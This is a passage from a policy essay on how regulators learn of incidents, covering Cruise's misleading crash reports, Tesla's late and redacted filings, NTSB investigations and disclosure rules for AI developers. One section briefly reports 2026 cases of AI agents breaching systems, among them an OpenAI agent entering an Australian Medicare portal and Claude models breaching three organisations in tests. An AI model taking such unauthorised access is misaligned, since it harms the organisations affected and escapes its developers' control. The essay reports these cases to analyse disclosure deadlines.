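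Cruise filed that report at 2:37 p.m., 57 minutes after sending NHTSA the video. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian's condition. One of them, thinking only of her condition, replied that there was none. The paralegal then told NHTSA that there were no updates, and no lawyer checked the filing.

Cruise's staff later argued that they had already given NHTSA the facts by sending the video. That is a fair argument against a plot, since a company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would be unlikely to send it the footage. But it does not excuse the reports, because an analyst searching NHTSA's crash reports for cars that drove on after hitting someone would not have found this crash. Only NHTSA received the video that day. The DMV, which was deciding whether Cruise's cars were safe to leave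 on the road, did not.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence to date did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted a harsher description of its conduct, admitting that it gave NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the admission in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024).

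The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The law firm's finding mainly concerned the spoken briefings, and the criminal charge concerned the written report. Intent to "influence" an investigation is also broader than intent to deceive, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. The admission is strong evidence that the report was false, but weaker evidence that anyone planned the omission from the start.

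It matters less to a regulator than to a prosecutor whether the person briefing the DMV on October 3 was dishonest or just hoping that somebody would ask. In either case, the DMV could not do its job that day.

### Two million dollars in fines

| Authority | Date | Payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Cruise must send the CPUC and NHTSA reports of collisions in California |
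| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | At least two years of extra reporting and regular meetings |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement |

Cruise first offered to pay the CPUC $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Cruise raised its offer, and Claims Journal (2024) reported that the final sum was the maximum allowed.

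NHTSA's *Consent Order* does not explain how the agency set the $1.5 million penalty. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 23, counting from NHTSA's filing dates. At today's maximum of $27,874 a day for each violation, that comes to about $1.5 million, so NHTSA may not have been able to ask for much more.

The three payments total $2,112,500. The commercial damage was much greater. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise lost its licence to run driverless cars in California, replaced its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016. GM attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and it might have withdrawn even if Cruise had handled the crash differently. But if Cruise's handling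 of the crash wasted even 1% of that investment, it cost GM nearly 50 times as much as the three payments.

### The permit changed Cruise's behaviour before any fine

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, 22 days after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. The DMV based the order, as filed with the CPUC, partly on the car's behavior and partly on the charge that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete, unedited data at first.

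Before the suspension, Cruise had been defensive. On October 13 its staff met NHTSA to discuss a new investigation of the company's cars, with talking points that described such investigations as "punitive". The day after the suspension, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel. On November 3 it filed a third report with NHTSA, and this time included the fact that the car had pulled the woman forward. One Cruise lawyer thought the addition unnecessary, but the chief legal officer insisted on it after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

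The first fine came seven months later. Fear of fines, the NHTSA investigation and a recall of 950 vehicles may also have contributed. One company's experience is not enough to separate these causes, but the sequence suggests that losing the permit had far more effect than the fines in the table.

The terms attached to NHTSA's fine were more useful than the money. Cruise had to review all its earlier crash reports, and it amended four that had omitted necessary details. Every 90 days it had to give NHTSA its mileage in each zip code, which the Standing General Order does not require. It also had to report the traffic violations it knew of and the safety metrics it would use to decide whether to expand or cut back its service. GM ended the robotaxi programme less than three months after these terms took effect, so nobody found out how well they would have worked on a growing fleet.

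Few regulators could repeat the DMV's sanction, because neither Tesla's Level 2 system nor a frontier model needs a California permit. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which is less than Cruise paid NHTSA.

### Tesla's late crash reports

Cruise reported on time but left out the main fact. In 2025 NHTSA found that Tesla had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes, and it opened an investigation, Audit Query AQ25002. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on September 25, lists more than 120 suspect reports.

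Tesla blamed its data collection. According to NHTSA, Tesla had recognised that some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes "were not identifying incidents as intended", and had begun reviewing older data. Faulty communication modules in some cars may also have kept crash information from reaching the company.

NHTSA asked Tesla to identify the date it first had notice of each crash and every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. It also asked how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data did not support. Tesla reported learning of crashes from a surprising range of sources, including the NTSB, an employee's spoken remark and a customer's request for personal data.

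In its September letter, NHTSA had also told Tesla to list any reportable crashes it knew of from customers' claims but had never reported. NHTSA replaced the letter on October 10 and dropped that request. In the new letter, it asked how Tesla handled such claims in general and why Tesla had not reported one particular crash that killed four people. It also extended the deadline by 15 days, to November 21. The list would have tested the completeness of Tesla's reports much more directly, though NHTSA did ask Tesla in the new letter to identify any data sources for which its reporting might still be incomplete.

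Tesla replied on the last day. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the reply secret "in perpetuity", partly because they revealed how the company finds and investigates incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding by early December 2026, so the public cannot tell whether Tesla's explanation covers all the late reports.

### Three AI companies and their dates

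A company may disclose an incident late for three reasons. It may know what happened and conceal it. It may not know yet, because it has not looked or its monitoring has failed. Or it may know that something went wrong and honestly need time to find out what. Outsiders can tell these apart only if they know when the event happened, when somebody at the company first knew and when the company told anyone. In Cruise's case, time-stamped messages showed all three times. For the AI incidents of 2026, the public record is much less complete.

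In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, one to three months later, and seems to have been slow to detect it. The Australian government heard on September 10, after OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 days. OpenAI may have needed that time to work out what the agent had done, but even a two-line warning would have let the government search its own records. By the EU Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI was late even if it found out on August 31.

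Google confirmed in September, only after a press report, that one of its tests in May had led to an incident. The dates don't show when Google found out. It may have known in May and kept quiet for about four months, or its monitoring may have failed and it learned of the incident from the reporter's questions. Either would merit a regulator's attention, but the two problems would need different remedies.

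On July 30, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for breaches. It was still up to about four months late for the organisations concerned, but a good rule would treat a company that discloses voluntarily better than one that discloses only after a journalist asks.

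### Deadlines that start at discovery

SB 53's 15 days, NHTSA's five days and the European deadlines all leave out the time a company takes to notice an incident.

Suppose one developer checks its agents' logs every day. It finds a reportable incident after one day, investigates for 20 days and tells the state on day 21, which breaks the 15-day rule. A second developer saves money on monitoring by checking its logs only twice a year. It finds a similar incident after 120 days and reports it ten days later, which is legal even though the state doesn't learn of the incident until day 130.

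Tesla's penalty for late reports can depend heavily on when it learned of each crash, and the evidence of that date is in Tesla's own systems. If Tesla had known of a crash from the beginning and reported it 90 days late, the maximum penalty for that report would be about $2.5 million. For 120 such reports, the total would exceed NHTSA's cap of $139 million. If Tesla learned of each crash only the day before it filed the report, it would owe nothing.

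The law also has to settle whose knowledge counts. A contractor at the scene of the Cruise crash saw a trail of blood within an hour or so. An engineer wrote about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., while the chief legal officer said he first heard of it around noon. The paralegal who wrote the report did not know about the dragging when he filed it. An AI developer could face the same problem if an engineer sees a strange log entry and the legal department hears about it weeks later. If an incident counts as discovered only when the lawyers learn of it, a company can delay discovery by not telling them.

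The deadline should therefore start when anyone working for the company knows of the event, or when a reasonably careful reader would have found it in data the company already holds. Each report should also state when the incident happened and when an employee first knew of it. NHTSA had to open an audit to ask Tesla for the second date, but a reporting form could include a field for it.

A deadline that started at the event itself would stop rewarding companies for not looking, but it could also discourage them from reporting what they found late. Such a deadline would have passed months before Anthropic disclosed its April breaches, giving the company a reason to stay silent. Some failures are also hard to detect, even for people who look carefully. It would be fairer to require a company to explain why it had not found an incident sooner if it reported it more than, say, 90 days after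 it happened. The state could then fine the company only if its monitoring had been unreasonably poor.

### Would harsher penalties make companies less candid?

Cruise's staff already regarded NHTSA's questions as punishment. They worried about leaks to the press and discussed legal concerns before giving the DMV its video. Heavier fines might have made them more guarded. A full account on the first morning would not have guaranteed that Cruise kept its permit, because the DMV also based its order on the car's behaviour. A company that expects to lose its permit anyway may withhold information and hope that nobody notices.

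Regulators should penalise a company's silence about an accident separately from the accident itself, and the penalty should grow each day the silence lasts. The CPUC's fine did this, but at $7,500 a day, two weeks of silence cost Cruise less than employing one engineer for a year. A higher daily rate would give a company that had already made a mistake a reason to correct it the same day, as Cruise had several chances to do on October 3 alone.

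Regulators can also reward candour, as the Justice Department did. The U.S. Attorney's Office said it agreed to defer prosecution partly because Cruise investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings and gave the government information it could not have got elsewhere. But Cruise offered to cooperate only after it learned that the government was investigating. If companies can get the same credit for cooperating that late, they have little reason to report earlier. A state that wanted AI developers to come forward as Anthropic did would have to reserve its most lenient treatment for those that report a problem before a victim, a journalist or an official discovers it.

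## Regulators' information demands and companies' confidentiality claims

A regulator that doubts a company's report can ask for the records behind it. NHTSA can ask in several ways, some more formal than others, and has recently used all of them with Tesla.

| Tool | How it works | Recent example | Penalty for not answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal letter or email | NHTSA asks questions, and the company may reply in a meeting | Questions about the Austin robotaxis, July 2025 | Usually none |
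| Information request | NHTSA sends written questions and document demands with a deadline, during an investigation | A request of October 27, 2025, in a defect investigation | Up to $27,874 a day |
| Audit query | NHTSA investigates whether a company has met a legal duty, sending information requests as it goes | Tesla's late crash reports | Up to $27,874 a day |
| Special order | The company must answer under oath | The Cybercab's certification | Up to $27,874 a day |

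At that rate, ignoring one request for a month would cost a company at most about $836,000. The oath may matter more to the people answering. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime even without an oath, but a sworn answer also identifies the officer who vouched for it.

Deadlines vary with the size of the task. Tesla took about six weeks to answer the October 27 request. On December 2 NHTSA asked for data on 22 crashes that Tesla had already reported, and Tesla filed the matching confidentiality request two weeks later. When NHTSA asked about eight more crashes in March 2026, Tesla took six days. NHTSA often grants extensions, as it did for the Cybercab order and the audit of late reports. Companies have a fair case for extensions, since a rushed answer is more likely to be wrong, but the cars usually stay on the road while NHTSA waits.

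The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed questions to Tesla on July 1, 2025, days after the company's robotaxi service began in Austin. According to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), the questions covered the size of the fleet, among other things. Tesla answered in meetings about a month later and asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential. NHTSA then posted its own email and a notice that no public version of the response was available.

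NHTSA got an answer fairly quickly by asking informally, which matters when a new service is growing. But when a company answers in a meeting, there may be no document to redact and release. The public could read NHTSA's question about the fleet's size but not the answer, which would have helped people interpret the crash reports that followed.

### How an answer stays secret

A company that wants NHTSA to withhold a document follows Part 512 of the federal transportation rules, *Confidential Business Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003). It sends a complete copy, a second copy with the confidential parts removed, a signed certificate, and an explanation of why release would do harm and how long the secrecy should last. NHTSA's chief counsel can accept the claim if the material is a trade secret, if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder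 for NHTSA to get information in future, or if the company supplied it voluntarily and does not normally publish it.

Until the counsel decides, NHTSA keeps the material secret and publishes only the redacted copy. If someone has requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the counsel is supposed to decide within 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and can extend the period. If nobody has, the rule requires a decision only within a "reasonable period", at the counsel's discretion. A company that loses can ask the counsel to reconsider, and the material stays secret in the meantime.

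Tesla's confidentiality claims are broad. In December 2025, as in the audit of late reports, it asked for secrecy "in perpetuity", this time for everything it had marked in its answer to the October 27 request. It argued that the documents might help competitors improve their software and their "internal investigative processes", and that "nefarious actors" might use them to smear its brand. If a rival learned to investigate crashes better, its customers would be safer, though Tesla would lose an advantage it had paid for. Tesla also said the documents contained full vehicle identification numbers, which could identify owners. It gave this as a reason to withhold the whole submission, though it is only a good reason to black out the numbers.

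FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from others. Courts used to ask whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, but Part 512 still includes it. The Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

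The newer test favours secretive companies. If two carmakers send NHTSA similar accounts of similar crashes, the one that has always kept its accounts private can probably claim they are confidential, but the one that has always published them can't. Since 2016, however, FOIA has also required an agency to show that it can reasonably foresee harm from releasing a document, so a company's habit of secrecy isn't enough to justify withholding it.

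The Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a case that shows how hard it is to challenge a confidentiality claim. Greenspan sued in 2022 for records of NHTSA's oversight of Tesla, arguing that Tesla's confidentiality claims had expired because NHTSA missed its 20-day deadline. In September 2025 a federal judge rejected this argument, ruling that a late decision does not make the material public. She also accepted NHTSA's evidence, which sorted the documents into dozens of categories and linked each to a specific harm that release would cause Tesla.

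NHTSA told the court that it had reviewed the withheld documents line by line. Such care is appropriate, but it takes far longer than marking a page "confidential". The rules let the chief counsel reject a confidentiality claim based on general assertions. Unless that happens, a company that marks too much as confidential gains months or years of secrecy even if it eventually loses.

### Three fields on a crash report

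The longest public argument over these rules concerns the crash reports companies file under the Standing General Order. A company may claim confidentiality for three fields: the automated system's version, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential".

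For nearly a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator that redacted the narrative in every crash report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published their narratives, often at some length. Tesla also redacted the narratives in its Level 2 driver-assistance reports, which were far more numerous, and The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 to obtain more of that data.

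Tesla opposed the newspaper's request. It argued that competitors could assess how well each version of its system worked and perhaps count the crashes linked to it, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The Drive quoted Tesla's warning of "financial and economic harm".

The judge largely agreed. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in April that the judge had found the version data and crash accounts confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown any harm from disclosing whether the system was operating in its intended conditions. A rival seems unlikely to learn much from that information.

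Tesla's argument about versions has some merit, because a rival could use several thousand crash records to follow its progress from one update to the next. But an owner deciding whether to trust the latest update would want the same information. The records are commercially valuable partly because they bear on safety, so a court that considers only the harm to Tesla will overlook the records' value to owners. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington said that competitive harm meant harm from rivals using the information, not simply from customers being unhappy about it. Tesla's worry about smears is mostly a worry about how customers will react.

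### What Tesla's 17 accounts revealed

In May 2026, weeks after largely winning in court, Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash accounts. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarised each one.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a robotaxi that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| A reversing car or a dog collided with a moving robotaxi | 2 |
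| The automated system hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the robotaxi into something | 2 |

The accounts mostly reflected well on Tesla. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions, said it had always suspected that other drivers caused many of the crashes. One of the six collisions with stationary objects followed a punctured tyre. The most serious injury happened when an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi moving forward at 2 mph, and Tesla's safety monitor then sought medical attention.

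Surprisingly, remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help after a robotaxi stopped and did not continue. A remote operator took control and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* noted that remote staff at other companies typically advise the software rather than drive the cars.

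Without the written accounts, outsiders would have taken both collisions for failures of the automated system. The form has a field for who was driving, and companies cannot claim it as confidential. But Tesla had left it blank or listed an operator inside the car. Tesla first listed a remote operator after a third such crash, in Houston, which Electrek (2026) reported that July. By then it had filed 22 robotaxi crash reports. If Tesla had filled in the field correctly from the start, everyone could have known who was driving without seeing text it considered sensitive.

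Tesla wrote the accounts, and even without redactions, each was only a few sentences long. They included no video and did not explain what the remote operators could see or why they drove into obstacles. No one learned how many miles the robotaxis had covered, either.

The release of Tesla's seventeen short crash descriptions caused no obvious commercial harm. Tesla launched the Cybercab in September and kept expanding its service. Waymo has published its crash descriptions for years and still provides most American robotaxi rides. The release weakens the claim that crash descriptions generally need protection, but it doesn't disprove what Tesla told the court. The seventeen descriptions reveal much less than version numbers for thousands of crashes would, and if a rival did learn something useful from them, outsiders would probably never know.

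Tesla did not extend the change to reports involving its Level 2 systems. In September 2026 Lambert found that Tesla still redacted the accounts in 99.9% of nearly 4,000 such reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla also still withheld the field on intended operating conditions, five months after the judge doubted the case for withholding it.

Lambert has been identifying some of the fatal crashes despite the redactions, by matching the city, vehicle and time in Tesla's reports with local news stories. The redactions therefore offer little privacy to the people involved in a well-publicised crash, but they still hide what Tesla told the government about it. Journalists are also less likely to trace a crash that injured someone but never made the news.

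### Waymo's permit application

Waymo has also gone to court to keep safety documents secret. Its application to California's DMV for permission to deploy its cars had to explain how the cars drove and how they worked with its support staff. In October 2021, somebody requested the application under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted version and released more after the requester objected. The DMV then said it would publish the full application unless a court stopped it.

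Waymo sued in January 2022. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* reported that the disputed material also covered how the software handled San Francisco's hills and one-way streets. Waymo warned of a "chilling effect across the industry" if its trade secrets became public. But Engadget noted that it was unclear whether all of the material was a trade secret or whether some of it could have answered the public's safety concerns.

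The Superior Court of California never heard that argument in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), because the DMV did not oppose Waymo's request for an injunction and the person who wanted the documents did not appear. The judge found it very likely that Waymo would win. She had detailed declarations from the company and no evidence that secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and nobody had told her of any urgent need for the information.

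The judge could hardly have ruled otherwise on that evidence. But an agency that already has the full documents has little reason to fight for their release, and an individual may not be able to afford a lawyer, so the company will often be the only party arguing about what the public needs to know. A state could have its attorney general or an independent lawyer argue for disclosure in such cases.

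People injured in crashes can sometimes learn more by suing the manufacturer, because they can demand evidence from it directly. *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Minsky, 2026) describes a July order requiring a Tesla engineer to disclose the publicly reported incidents in an internal database. Each such order helps one set of plaintiffs, and the court can require them to keep the documents private.

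### Demands on AI developers

The European Commission's AI Office gained similar powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request technical documents, test models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

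The AI Office sent two sets of questions. The first covered how developers secure their models, arrange independent outside evaluations and monitor them after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. It also covered how they comply with copyright law.

The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead, because a company need not answer a "simple" request about some other AI systems. It can still be fined for a false answer. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding, and a provider that ignores one or answers inaccurately can face the AI Act's maximum fine. A large developer therefore risks a far larger fine by not answering than a carmaker, which faces $27,874 a day.

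If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and their complaints may help the office decide what to ask. NHTSA similarly gets leads from car owners' complaints.

The public can see less of the European Commission's requests to AI developers than of an NHTSA investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). NHTSA normally identifies the company and publishes its questions, even when it withholds every answer. The Commission could do the same without revealing any trade secrets, though it might reasonably delay publishing a question that would expose an unfixed weakness.

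On September 30, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can compel companies to produce documents in such investigations, but federal law exempts those documents from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. If the inquiry ends without a lawsuit, a settlement or a report, the public may never learn what the companies handed over.

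### What SB 53 lets a developer remove

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its safety framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction is meant to protect, and keep the full version for five years.

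These explanations could be useful, since a reader who learns that a developer removed the names of its security suppliers will probably be less concerned than one who learns that it removed a failed test. But the Act does not provide for a review like the one in Part 512, where a carmaker sends NHTSA the full document and a lawyer there decides whether to accept the company's confidentiality claim. An AI developer makes the redactions itself and keeps the only complete copy, which California's attorney general could see only by demanding it in an investigation or a lawsuit.

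SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and employees' reports under the Act's whistleblower provisions from the public records law. The state may share incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks of doing so.

California's exemption for AI incident reports is much broader than NHTSA's rule for crash reports. NHTSA publishes most of each report and lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields, whereas California withholds the entire report, including facts whose release would harm nobody. A state could publish the developer's name, the dates of the event and its discovery, the type of incident, and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The developer could request a delay if publishing even those facts would help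 an intruder.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies tend to put several kinds of secret under one label, but each needs different treatment.

| Reason | Example from driving | Example from frontier AI | When the reason expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How Waymo's cars work with support staff | Training methods | When rivals know or no longer need the method |
| Security | A flaw that would let someone send commands to a car | Gaps in the protection of model weights | Usually after the company has fixed the flaw |
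| Information that would help an attacker | Nothing on a comparable scale | A model's correct answers about making a biological weapon | Possibly not for many years |

The first two also arise with automated vehicles. The third has no close match, because reading about a car crash does not give anyone a new way to kill thousands of people. Some knowledge of robotaxis can be misused. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its hood, but the operator could fix this by sending someone to remove the cone.

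A developer cannot take back a working recipe for a weapon once it has been released. The recipe is dangerous no matter who owns it or whether a competitor already has it, so rules written for trade secrets are a poor fit. Under Part 512, NHTSA's rule on confidential business information, companies must explain how release would harm them, but the harm that matters for this kind of information is harm to the public.

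The risk of helping someone make a weapon is the best argument for giving AI developers more secrecy than carmakers, but it applies to only a small part of the information they hold. A developer can withhold the questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of pathogens and still publish how many it asked, the model's score, how human experts did and whether the safeguards were on. Nobody could learn to make a weapon from that information. An attacker could use the scores to choose which model to try first, but developers often reveal that anyway when they announce that a model has reached a dangerous threshold.

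A company should therefore have to give the reason for each redaction and say when it expects that reason to expire. Part 512 already calls for an expected duration, and "in perpetuity" is rarely convincing for software that changes every few weeks. The chief counsel can reopen an old decision because time has passed, but someone has to remember to do it. An automatic expiry date, with a chance for the company to renew its claim, would be more reliable.

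### Who should see the full record?

A disclosure rule could give the public a summary, let approved researchers see more of the evidence under controlled conditions, and give the regulator the full record. For a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, the public would see the scores and methods. Researchers might examine a sample of the model's answers to check the scoring, and a few cleared officials could see every question.

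NHTSA already has the public and official versions of this system, but no regular way for outside researchers to study what it withholds. The EU's Digital Services Act created one for large online platforms, with national regulators approving the researchers. A company that chose the researchers itself might avoid the most critical ones. A regulator should also decide what researchers must leave out of their published work, or a company could claim trade secrecy to suppress an embarrassing result.

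A government office that stored full records of every developer's weapons tests and security weaknesses would become an attractive target for spies. Officials could instead read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and take away only their notes, as long as the developer had to preserve the originals. This would be slower and would work badly for evidence that officials need to run through their own software, but most reports contain nothing dangerous enough to require it.

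Other companies also need to know what went wrong. Bauranov's essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months after Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian. Like Cruise's car, it then tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA describe such a hazard to all operators and require each to show that its own cars no longer have it. Nobody would have to reveal code. More publicity alone might not have helped, because everyone in the industry already knew what Cruise's car had done.

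### Too few people to read the answers

Regulators need officials with enough time and skill to read what companies send. Bauranov reports that NHTSA lost 25% of its staff in 2025, as robotaxi services were expanding. A smaller agency can still send a long list of questions, but it will take longer to understand the answers and decide on the accompanying confidentiality claims. The material stays secret until the agency decides, so losing staff makes NHTSA less transparent even if the disclosure rules stay the same.

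Suppose, for illustration, that a company marks 10,000 pages as confidential, which it could do in minutes. A reviewer who can check 100 pages a day would need 100 working days, or about five months, to review them all.

The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and will have support from a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can help interpret a difficult test, but it cannot replace full-time staff who follow up every late or evasive answer. In its first month of enforcement, the office sent questions to more than 30 companies, not counting the developers it asked about safety.

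Agencies could hire more people to review confidentiality claims, and they could also reduce the number of claims that need review. NHTSA's chief counsel can already rule on a whole class of information at once, and could reject blanket claims without reading every page. NHTSA could go further when it turns the Standing General Order into a permanent regulation, by stating in advance that it will publish every crash account. A company could then no longer say that it had supplied the account under an assurance of privacy, which would weaken its case for withholding the account under Exemption 4. It could still put a genuine trade secret in a separate, protected attachment.

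The companies might respond by writing blander accounts, but NHTSA can demand more detail about any crash, and Waymo and Zoox have written informative accounts that the public can read.

A state office could check a random sample of each AI developer's redactions against the full documents and fine developers that had hidden something without a good reason. Because developers wouldn't know which redactions the office would check, they would have to be able to defend all of them. Checking 20 redactions a year would take a small team a few weeks, and SB 53 already requires developers to keep the originals.

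## Independent investigators after an incident

NHTSA investigates a crash to find out whether a company broke a rule or sold a defective product, so the company has a reason to volunteer as little as possible. The NTSB, which has no regulatory powers, investigates why the crash happened.

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that the board could criticise the department's agencies. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and they vote on major reports in public. These arrangements protect the board better from regulators and companies than from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term had ended.

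### Powers, parties and the public docket

NTSB investigators can enter property, inspect records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. A federal court can enforce the subpoenas. The board chooses which road crashes to investigate and takes on only a few of the millions that happen each year.

The NTSB has about 400 staff and cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, locomotive and driving system, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved in an accident, which it calls parties. A party's engineers help to collect and interpret the facts but take no part in the analysis, though the party can submit its own view of the cause. The party may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants, and it may not publish information from the investigation without the NTSB's permission.

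The NTSB puts interview transcripts, technical reports and other evidence in a public docket, usually before it decides the cause, so readers can check its conclusions against the evidence. Federal law bars people from using the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, although they can use many of the underlying facts. A company therefore has somewhat less to fear from explaining its mistakes.

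The final report states a probable cause and makes nonbinding recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

### Tempe and Mountain View

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Uber became a party to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, and its engineers helped investigators reconstruct what the software had done.

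The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the software identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before reacting, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

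The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause in November 2019. But it also blamed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision, which it traced to the company's inadequate safety culture. An inquiry limited to who broke the law might have stopped at the driver. Uber had changed its testing practices by the time the report came out.

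Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla also joined the investigation as a party, but within a week it published its own account. It wrote that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for the six seconds before the crash.

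Tesla's statement was accurate but left out important context. The NTSB's preliminary report, published that June, showed that the warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash and that the car had detected Huang's hands on the steering wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds.

The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation in April 2018 for releasing information without permission. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw because the rules would have stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot's safety. Its objection has some merit, because news coverage can damage a company long before a final report appears, and an innocent company may have to stay silent in the meantime. But Tesla held the data, so nobody else could correct its version of events until the NTSB published more.

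The investigation continued after Tesla's removal because the NTSB could still compel the company to supply evidence. In February 2020 the board found that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The board also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers' attention.

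Independent findings can also help a company. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covered a 2026 crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Tesla could have published the same data itself, but many people would have doubted it.

### How often have others followed its advice?

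The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. They have adopted a smaller share of its main recommendations on automated driving.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| 2017, to Tesla and five other carmakers: limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they suit, and monitor drivers better | The other five had replied by February 2020, but Tesla had not |
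| 2017, to NHTSA: require reports of incidents, crashes and miles driven with automated systems on | NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, but not mileage |
| 2019, to NHTSA: require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars, and evaluate them | They remain voluntary |
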